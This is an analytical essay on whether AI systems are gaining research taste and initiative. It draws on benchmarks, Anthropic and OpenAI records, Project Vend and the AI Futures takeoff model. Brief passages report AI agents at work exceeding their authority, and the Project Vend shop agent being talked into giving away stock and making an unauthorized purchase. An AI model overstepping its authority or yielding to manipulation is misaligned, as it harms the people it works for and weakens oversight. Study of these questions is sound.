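ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change". The strongest argument for this description is that Astra made a leap in one ability. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, both with the Standard harness. In the ECI equation, that gain equals 15 ECI points if the benchmark's slope is 0.2, or 5 points if it is 0.6. The general trend would give about 2.5 points in the two months between the models.

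But the scoring makes progress look more sudden than it was. A model's score rises from 25 to 100 percent when it goes from using twice as many actions as humans to using the same number. OpenAI's experiment also showed that GPT-5.6 Sol was better at these games than its score of 7.8 percent suggests. Nobody had published an expected range for Astra's score beforehand. There probably was a leap, but we can't say how large.

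Astra solved these games more efficiently than the human baseline. But one benchmark can't show a break in the general trend, and Astra's ECI in September was within the range that Epoch AI had forecast. It is also unclear what the result means for practical work, because the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world, as ARC Prize notes.

Developers may also have trained models for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one familiar type of puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. These results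 are consistent with training on similar games, but they don't show whether Anthropic did this.

### Persistence on a set task

People who solved an ARC-AGI-3 game usually took less than ten minutes. METR's time horizon covers much longer work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which starts by timing skilled people on software and research tasks. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a curve that we can write as:

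chance of success = σ(b × (log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. If H is ten hours and b is 0.6, the model would succeed at 65 percent of five-hour tasks and 80 percent of two-hour tasks. So a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that we could safely leave the model alone for ten hours. The horizon is also measured in human time, so the model may finish a ten-hour task much faster.

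The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is about threefold growth per year. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which is about seventeenfold growth per year. METR later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

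The same multiple can represent different amounts of progress, depending on the starting time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

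In 2026 the best models reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few of the longest ones, so one more success or failure can change the estimate a lot.

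METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

A model can have a long horizon without initiative. A model that could finish any piece of software we described, but did nothing until we described one, would have an unlimited horizon and no initiative.

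The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the original tasks all came from software engineering or research. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons on real work inside AI companies are much shorter.

### Running a business

Running a business leaves an agent with more to decide. In a simulation such as Vending-Bench, the agent manages a vending-machine business, ordering stock and setting prices to make money. Nobody tells it what to do each day. Some mistakes show up only much later, for example when a forgotten order leaves the machine empty.

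Testers of such an agent should report how often a run collapses and whether the agent recovers from its mistakes, as well as its average profit. If nine simulated businesses end with $5,000 and the tenth ends with nothing, the average is $4,500, the same as if all ten had ended with $4,500. An owner with only one business would care about the difference.

A simulation also limits what the agent can choose. The agent can't decide that vending machines are a poor investment and do something else unless the programmers allowed for that. People can give broader instructions outside a simulation. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a newsletter writer told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of the writer's time each month.

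The model considered 22 ideas and picked a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before the projects went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and proposed prices and a marketing plan. The writer had asked for money and left the choice of business open, so the model needed some taste as well as persistence.

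One example can't show that the agent chose well. Nobody tried the other 21 ideas, and an impressive plan may still attract no customers. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study rated AI research ideas much higher before anyone had carried them out. Testers can use a simulation, which gives a clear score but offers only the options somebody programmed, or a real market, which offers nearly every option but takes months and involves a lot of luck. In both cases, a person has still told the agent to make money.

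### Acting without being asked

The researcher who corrected an error in her department's dataset wasn't pursuing a goal anyone had given her. To test a model for this kind of initiative, we need to count both the times it misses a chance to help and the times it steps in when nobody wants it to.

Suppose an assistant watches someone work through 100 situations, and help would be welcome in 10 of them. Four assistants might behave like this:

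| Assistant | Times it steps in | Useful | Unwanted | Missed chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cautious | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Eager | 20 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Constant | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 |

The idle assistant does the right thing in 90 situations out of 100 and the eager one in only 86, so ranking them by accuracy would favor doing nothing. Precision and recall are better measures. Precision is the share of interventions that were useful, and recall is the share of chances to help that the assistant took. The cautious assistant has 83 percent precision and 50 percent recall, while the eager one has 40 percent precision and 80 percent recall.

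A tester can combine the two into a single number called F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The cautious assistant scores higher, at 0.63 to the eager one's 0.53. But F1 doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. If a missed chance does as much harm as five unwanted interruptions, the eager assistant is better, because its mistakes do as much harm as 22 interruptions (2 × 5 + 12), compared with 26 for the cautious one (5 × 5 + 1).

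The right amount of initiative therefore depends on what is at stake. Let b be the benefit of stepping in when help is welcome, c the cost when it isn't, and p the chance that it is welcome. An assistant should step in when:

p > c / (b + c)

If stepping in has a benefit of 5 when the assistant is right and a harm of 1 when it is wrong, the assistant should step in whenever it is more than about 17 percent sure it is right. Those values might suit a short message pointing out an error. If deleting the faulty data would have the same benefit but a mistake would do a harm of 20, the assistant should be at least 80 percent sure before deleting it. An agent with good judgment will often warn people about a problem without fixing it, especially since AI agents at work have sometimes exceeded their authority.

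A test also has to separate initiative from the ability to spot problems. A tester could put an error in a dataset and give the model some other task that uses the data, also asking it to check for errors in half of the runs. If the model finds the error 90 percent of the time when asked, but mentions it only 30 percent of the time otherwise, it has the ability but lacks the initiative. The test should include clean datasets too, to measure how often the model raises false alarms or changes things without permission.

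### Whether these abilities follow general capability

Persistence mostly improves with general capability. Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizon closely follows a model's general capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. We would expect general progress to improve all of these.

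On ARC-AGI-3, each generation has tended to do better than the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.5 percent, and Opus 4.8 had 1.5 percent according to Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, before Opus 5 reached 30. Size seems to matter even more. These are some results for recent small models and one large one from ARC Prize, which has used the ARC-AGI name for three different tests:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
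|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |

In the first two tests, a model must infer a rule from a few finished examples. Small models now do this well, but they make almost no progress when they have to act to find the information. The harness may explain part of the gap, because the small models may not have had the adapter. But Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent even with the Standard harness.

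The pattern has exceptions. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 beat Anthropic's Fable models of the time, which scored around 20 percent, although Fable 5 was stronger on many general benchmarks. So the ability to explore rises with general capability but also seems to depend on how a developer trains a model.

The effect of capability on initiative is harder to predict. A more capable model should be better at telling whether help is welcome, but how sure it needs to be before it steps in depends largely on what its developer rewards. A developer whose customers complain about unrequested changes can train a very capable model to wait for instructions. If a new model takes more initiative, it may have better judgment, or it may just need less certainty before acting. We can only tell which by looking at its unwanted interventions as well as its useful ones.

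### Choosing which problems matter

METR's November update included a task that comes closer to choosing a problem. Models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results contrast sharply with the models' progress on long software tasks, though the result on evaluation design depends on the standards of one organization's staff, who know exactly what they need.

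Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to release a related test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

None of these tests follows an agent for months while it decides which problems are worth working on, drops some and takes up others. Such a test would be out of date almost as soon as it finished. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the best models at the end of a six-month test will have horizons nearly three times as long as the best models had at the start.

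## Evidence from AI systems at work

Companies that use AI agents every day have months of records of real work. Their staff give models problems that matter, and often nobody knows in advance what a good answer would look like. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which published most of these records, sell the models, choose which figures to release, and mostly use their own models as raters.

### Picking the next step in a research session

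Anthropic's next-step comparison from June 2026 tests research taste in real work more directly than any other company record. It covers 129 moments from sessions in which researchers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. At each moment the researcher had taken a detour, and a Claude judge that knew the outcome compared the researcher's step with a model's. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of these comparisons, Opus 4.6 about 55 percent, Opus 4.7 about 59 percent, and Mythos Preview 64 percent.

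A 51 percent win rate doesn't show parity, because the researcher chose badly at every one of these moments. An ordinary club player would often find a better move than a grandmaster if we looked only at moves the grandmaster later regretted.

To match the researchers, a model would have to win half of all comparisons, with their good and bad decisions counted together. Suppose that every decision is either a detour or a strong move, that d is the share of detours, and that Mythos Preview wins 20 percent of the time against strong moves, as the models did in Anthropic's separate check. Then it equals the researchers when:

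0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d) = 0.5

This gives d = 0.68, so Mythos Preview would match the researchers only if they went wrong in about two decisions out of three. For Opus 4.5 to match them, they would have to go wrong in 97 percent. These figures are rough, because many real decisions fall somewhere between a detour and a strong move, but Anthropic's researchers presumably go wrong less often than that. The models also fell well short of researchers on *TASTE*, which didn't select for human errors.

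The series is better evidence of progress from one model to the next. The 13-point rise is about twice the standard error expected if the two models' results were independent, and the intermediate models' scores fall between theirs, so the improvement was probably real. It looks slow compared with progress on ordinary benchmarks. At 15 ECI points a year, five months of progress would raise a score from 51 to about 78 percent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2. But mistakes by the judge would pull every model's score toward 50 percent and make the improvement look smaller than it is.

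The judge also knew where the researcher's step had led, but nobody carried out the model's step. A suggestion that would have caused its own detour could look fine, just as the AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study looked better before anyone tried them. The judge could also credit a model for a lucky guess that pointed toward the eventual answer.

The decisions were also fairly small. Research taste includes knowing whether a training run is worth doing, as well as what to check after it crashes.

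Claude improved much more at reaching goals that somebody else had set. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Even so, Claude was far ahead of people on this task while it was behind them at choosing the next step.

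### What counts as success

Anthropic also sorts its employees' tasks by difficulty and tracks how often Claude succeeds at them. The most open-ended tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude's success rate on these reached 76 percent in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Another Claude rates each session, counting it as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

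In one such session, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

Claude had to explore to find the cause, but it didn't need much taste to recognize success, because the jobs either crashed or didn't. Since open-ended problems can have answers that are easy to check, the 76 percent doesn't measure how well Claude does when the quality of an answer is a matter of judgment.

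Part of the rise may also come from which tasks engineers chose to give Claude. If they learned which problems it could handle and kept the others for themselves, its success rate would rise even if the model stayed the same. They may instead have given it harder problems as it improved, in which case the rise understates its progress. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in the workload can affect the rate in the short term.

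Success rates depend heavily on how success is defined. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of Claude Code users in general, counts a session as a verified success only if there is hard evidence, such as passing tests. Users whom its classifier rated as novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, but at least partial success in 77 percent.

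OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person had to help. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), more than half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 70 percent of all tasks of that length, for example, they completed fewer than 35 percent without help. We can't compare these figures with Anthropic's 76 percent, because Anthropic counts only sessions that needed no corrections.

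OpenAI says that success rates on real research tasks generally increased from January to July 2026 across several levels of difficulty. Ramez Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) describes performance in the same data as flat. General capability rose a good deal in those months, so if Naam is right, the gains on benchmarks did little to improve performance on these tasks. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine, probably including many where it takes taste to tell good work from bad, so neither reading is strong evidence about taste.

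### An "intern" and a "leader"

OpenAI published these figures on September 6, 2026, when it announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system needs persistence and technical skill, but people choose its tasks. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

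Eleven days later, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. This sounds like a much bigger role than an intern's, but the difference is mostly in the words. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from AL0 to AL5 developed by Epoch AI. Using the figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, we can work out roughly how the work was divided in August 2026:

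| Level | What the AI does | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Below AL3 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | Over 64% |
| AL4 ("leads") | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do about it, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |

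The scale includes choosing problems only at AL5, a level Claude hasn't reached in any part of the work Anthropic measured. At AL4, a person still writes the prompt. The index therefore measures how long a piece of work people hand over at once, and Claude could keep rising toward 100 percent at AL4 even if people chose every project.

The share at AL4 could also have risen from under 1 to 26 percent after only a small improvement, if Claude fell just short of doing most of the work on many tasks in February and just passed that threshold in August. We would need the shares at every level in both months to know how much changed.

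Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models for the ratings. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A message such as "Claude did the whole analysis" doesn't show how often its writer had to step in. Independent raters could check a sample of the tasks by talking to the people involved.

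### Who decides and who executes

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* examines the division of labor between users and Claude more closely, in about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model identifies the meaningful decisions in each session and attributes each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorts them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

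On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions. Claude took about 16 actions per user message when it made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions, and about 8 when the user made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions.

These shares show who made the decisions, but not who would have made them better. People may keep the planning because they are better at it, or only because the project is theirs. A homeowner decides where a new window should go even if the architect has better taste. The shares are also averaged over seven months, so they can't show whether people handed over more of the planning as the models improved. And the study left out non-interactive use, where the agent presumably makes more of the decisions.

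OpenAI found even less planning by agents. It sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by type of work, and high-level planning was still a minimal share in August 2026. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, and decisions take few words. "Run the seventh experiment" is four words, while the code for the experiment may be thousands. So an agent could influence many plans even if planning stayed a small share of its output.

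The Claude Code study has better evidence that the user's judgment still matters. A model rated each user's expertise at the task based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they more often corrected Claude or were corrected by it. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules her script had to enforce. Claude took about 12 actions on average in response to a message from an expert, compared with about 5 for a novice. Sessions by users rated intermediate or higher reached verified success 28 to 33 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for novices.

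Expertise also helped in sessions that ran into trouble. Experts still reached verified success in 15 percent of these sessions, compared with 4 percent for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

Anthropic compared sessions that matched on type of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group, so the gap doesn't only reflect experts choosing easier tasks. But the expertise rating may be partly circular, because a user whose session is going badly may give vaguer directions and get corrected more often, which makes them look like a novice.

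If expertise does cause the difference, most of the benefit comes from becoming competent, since the gap between novices and intermediate users was larger than the gap between intermediate users and experts. People who expect human taste to stay valuable usually have exceptional judgment in mind, but the study found only a modest extra benefit from expertise beyond the intermediate level. That benefit could be larger on the hardest projects, which are a small part of what people do with Claude Code.

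In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned a paper that people used to cite on the value of human judgment, saying it had no confidence in the data or the findings. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, reported that an AI tool had helped materials scientists discover 44 percent more materials. It claimed that the best scientists had almost doubled their output because they could tell which of the tool's suggestions were promising, while the weakest third had gained little. The paper is therefore no evidence that good judgment becomes more valuable when machines supply the ideas.

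Reports from AI companies suggest that choosing what to pursue has become a bottleneck. Anthropic says its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations with AI than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work in August for every workday of human labor, and the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. Paul Graham predicted this kind of scarcity, which makes good choices more valuable whether people or AI systems make them.

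### Faster research without better taste

If AI systems were acquiring research taste, the companies that use them might make faster progress. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration, according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the card's estimate as a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5, released in October, put the speedup at 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

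A newer and more independent estimate is higher still. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It reported on November 5 that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR also said Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

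So the Opus 5.5 card is no longer good evidence against a twofold speedup, though a smaller speedup remains possible. METR's wider range, which allows for more sources of error, is 1.3 to 3 times.

METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI use accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. But this doesn't require AI to have good research taste. If a researcher can test five ideas in the time one used to take, her laboratory will move faster even if she still picks all five. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI advances research mainly by assisting people rather than by making fully autonomous contributions. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

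The index behind the 1.9 also covers mostly tasks that are easy to check, as METR points out, so it could rise quickly without any improvement in taste. Anthropic's employees gave a much larger estimate in informal Slack polls, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

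Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

A model with a high ECI can still fall short of what an employer expects. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a report from November 17, 2026, in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI. This is one organization's standard, and people who have done a job for years may not notice how much unwritten knowledge it requires. But METR's staff reached a similar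 verdict on the evaluations that models designed for them. In both cases, the models had to satisfy people who would have used the work, which is harder than satisfying a grader.

### Shops run by AI

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent decided what to stock, what to charge and which requests to turn down. It looked for suppliers on the web and talked to customers over Slack, while people did the physical work.

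The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, and it started taking advance orders after an employee suggested the idea. But it had poor commercial judgment, and the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed out the problem, the agent announced that it would end the discounts, then brought them back within days.

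Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. By then, newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5) were running shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with losses had become rare. Anthropic had also given the agent better tools, including records of what each item had cost, and required it to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Those procedures seem to have helped a lot, so we can't credit the newer models with all of the improvement. A second agent acting as chief executive was less useful because it approved most requests for lenient treatment.

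Customers outside Anthropic tried harder to take advantage of the agent. In late 2025, journalists at The Wall Street Journal, who had a similar machine in their newsroom, talked the agent into giving away nearly all its stock and buying a PlayStation 5 as a marketing expense.

These agents made many decisions without asking anyone, but often gave in when they should have refused. AI agents at work in 2026 also acted beyond their authority, so agents can take more initiative without having the judgment to use it well.

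The models in these shops are now old, so their losses are weak evidence of how well a current model would do. Anthropic could measure progress more fairly by having several generations of Claude run the same shop with the same tools and procedures, and having customers try the same tricks on each. If later models made more money and were harder to fool, we could be more confident that their judgment had improved.

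## Forecasting models and expert forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will do research on its own depend heavily on how fast its taste improves, which nobody has measured well. The most detailed attempt to put numbers on this comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI goes from writing all of a company's code to far surpassing people at every mental task in about a year. The group described a new mathematical model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) and has revised its forecasts several times in 2026.

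The model divides AI research into research taste and coding, which here means all the work of carrying out experiments. Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, explains in the podcast interview AXRP's *50* (2026) that the group pays so much attention to taste because better taste gets more out of each experiment. A company that could write any program instantly would still have a limited number of processors to run its experiments on.

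### How the model turns taste into a number

The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. The median researcher at a leading AI company has a taste of 1, and someone with a taste of 2 makes as much progress with one experiment as the median researcher makes with two. Human taste follows a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7.

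That percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, so the factor is 3.7^(1/3.1), or about 1.53.

The model places AI systems on the same scale:

AI taste in standard deviations = slope × log₁₀(effective compute) + constant

If the slope is 1, a tenfold increase in effective compute (training compute times the efficiency of the methods) raises an AI system's taste by one standard deviation, which multiplies it by 1.53. That is 0.61 doublings of taste for 3.32 doublings of effective compute, or about 0.18 doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute.

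The model's published median figures imply a somewhat steeper slope. They appear to give 0.248 doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute, which works out to about 1.35 standard deviations for every tenfold increase. This is what the two slopes mean for an AI system that starts out level with the median researcher:

| Increase in effective compute | Taste with a slope of 1 | Taste with a slope of 1.35 |
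|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 times | 3.6 | 5.5 |

With the steeper slope, the system would match the best researcher in a thousand after a 200-fold increase in effective compute. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa assumes that training compute is growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency 5-fold. Effective compute would then grow 13-fold a year, and the system would go from matching the median researcher to matching the best in about two years.

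Taste affects progress through what the model calls research effort:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends, with diminishing returns, on the company's computing power for experiments and on how much coding its people and AI systems can do. Doubling that computing power multiplies its contribution by only about 1.6, while doubling taste doubles research effort.

AI taste starts to matter before it matches that of the best human researchers. In the model, AI systems replace the researchers they are better than, and the company's taste is the average taste of the resulting group. Suppose five researchers have tastes of 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.3 and 2, an average of 1.12. An AI system with a taste of 1 replaces the two weakest, and the average rises to 1.26. If the system's taste then doubles to 2, the average rises to 2. So an improving system can make little difference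 at first and a large one soon afterwards.

### When better taste leads to still better taste

Better taste makes research more productive, which makes training more efficient, which gives the next AI system better taste. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on two quantities. The first, m, is the number of doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute. The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as the number of times a company must double its cumulative research effort to double the efficiency of its software.

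If m is greater than β, each doubling of the company's research speed takes less time than the one before, even if the company gets no more computers and no better at coding. The model's creators call this a taste-only singularity. The acceleration continues until taste approaches whatever limit there is.

To see why, let S be software efficiency. In the model, its growth rate is proportional to research effort divided by S^β. If only taste is changing, research effort is proportional to S^m, which gives:

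growth rate of S ∝ S^(m − β)

In the model's median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so the exponent is slightly negative. Software has to become about 16 times as efficient for taste to double. By then its growth rate has fallen by 17 percent, so the next doubling of taste takes about 20 percent longer than the last.

If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 percent longer than the one before, five doublings take 7.4 years. In the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so five would take 2.8 years.

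The group doesn't know the true values of the model's inputs, so it ran the model many times with values drawn from ranges. With Lifland's ranges, successive doublings got faster in 38 percent of the runs, and in 17 percent they sped up at least as much as in the *AI 2027* model.

Small changes would turn the median case into a singularity. Raising the slope from 1.35 to about 1.7 standard deviations per tenfold increase would be enough. So would keeping the slope the same and assuming that the best researcher in a thousand is 5.3 times as good as the median one, instead of 3.7 times.

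*On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues for such a loop without the equations. It adds that a researcher with enough taste wouldn't need new experiments, because she could infer what she needed from past ones. That seems doubtful if, as some people argue, taste comes from seeing experiments and goes out of date. Two theories that fit all the existing results can also predict different results for the next experiment, and she couldn't determine which is right by taste alone, however good her taste was.

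AI could still improve very quickly without a taste-only singularity, because companies will also have more computers and better coding. The model gave a 43 percent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland used his judgment to raise that to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

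### Which inputs are data and which are guesses

The post that introduced the model warns that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The inputs that matter most for taste are closer to guesses:

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β) | The history of AI progress since the early 2010s |
| Effective compute needed to automate coding | METR's time horizons, extended into the future, and a guess about how long a horizon is enough |
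| How much better the top researchers are than the median | Mostly surveys of people's opinions |
| How fast AI taste rises with effective compute | How fast AI moved through the human range in other fields |
| AI taste when coding is first automated | Largely a guess |

The group used one of the surveys, which had only 12 respondents, to check whether taste is lognormally distributed. If it is, one standard deviation should multiply taste by the same factor near the top of the profession as it does nearer the middle. The answers fitted this well. The median ratio between the two factors was 1.01 if the respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. But these are 12 people's impressions of their colleagues, and they might all share the same mistaken idea of how much the best researchers matter.

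The slope has the weakest support. The group estimated it from how long AI took to go from typical to top human performance on a range of other measures. Those measures cover skills that people have found a way to score, and AI may improve faster at skills that are easy to score. If so, the slope for research taste could be lower than the average slope for those skills. Lifland told AXRP that how quickly taste improves with general capability "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least".

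Researchers could measure this slope by giving an outcome test, such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments, to AI models and to a large group of researchers. Suppose one model does better than 50 percent of the researchers, and another with ten times the effective compute does better than 84 percent. The slope is then 1. If the second model did better than 91 percent, the slope would be about 1.35. At 96 percent it would be about 1.7, which is enough for a taste-only singularity. With 100 researchers, the margin of error on 91 percent is about 6 points, so even a fairly large study might not distinguish 91 percent from 96 percent. The study would also have to show that people who do well on the test get more out of their experiments.

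We can't get the number from existing experiments. TASTE was too small to show whether newer models do better, and Anthropic's next-step comparisons covered only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that the studies by Si and Wen show models from about a year earlier were already roughly within the range of PhD students at top institutions. That reading seems generous, because the AI ideas in Si's study lost their lead once they were carried out, and Wen's system was specially trained.

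The model also can't serve as evidence that taste will follow general capability, because it assumes this. One of its equations has taste rising with effective compute, and the model also assumes a correlation between how quickly coding and taste improve. If taste needs its own kind of training and developers don't find one, taste could fail to improve as effective compute grows.

### Kwa's objections

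Kwa studied the model closely and raised several objections in the comments on the group's post. One was that averaging underrates the top researchers, a few of whom set the direction for everyone else and so probably add more to a company's taste than their share of the staff would suggest. The model's creators agreed, and had meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time. They added that the model also leaves out how human and AI taste might complement each other.

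Kwa also doubts that the scale means anything far above the human range. The formula implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median taste (3.7³), and Kwa has no idea whether anybody could find ideas that much better. The creators replied that the full model has a ceiling on taste, so growth slows as taste approaches it, and that the exponential formula is a good approximation around the human range. Their evidence for this was the survey of 12 people, which is little help at nine standard deviations because nobody has observed a researcher that far above the median.

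A third suggestion, with larger implications, is Kwa's idea that coding and research taste may be two ends of one spectrum, from small tasks to large ones. Planning a program already involves deciding what to try first and when to give up on an approach. If he is right, AI should develop taste soon after it can do long coding tasks. Anthropic's records suggest that the two skills can at least improve at different speeds, since Claude became far better than people at speeding up code while it was still worse than them at choosing the next step.

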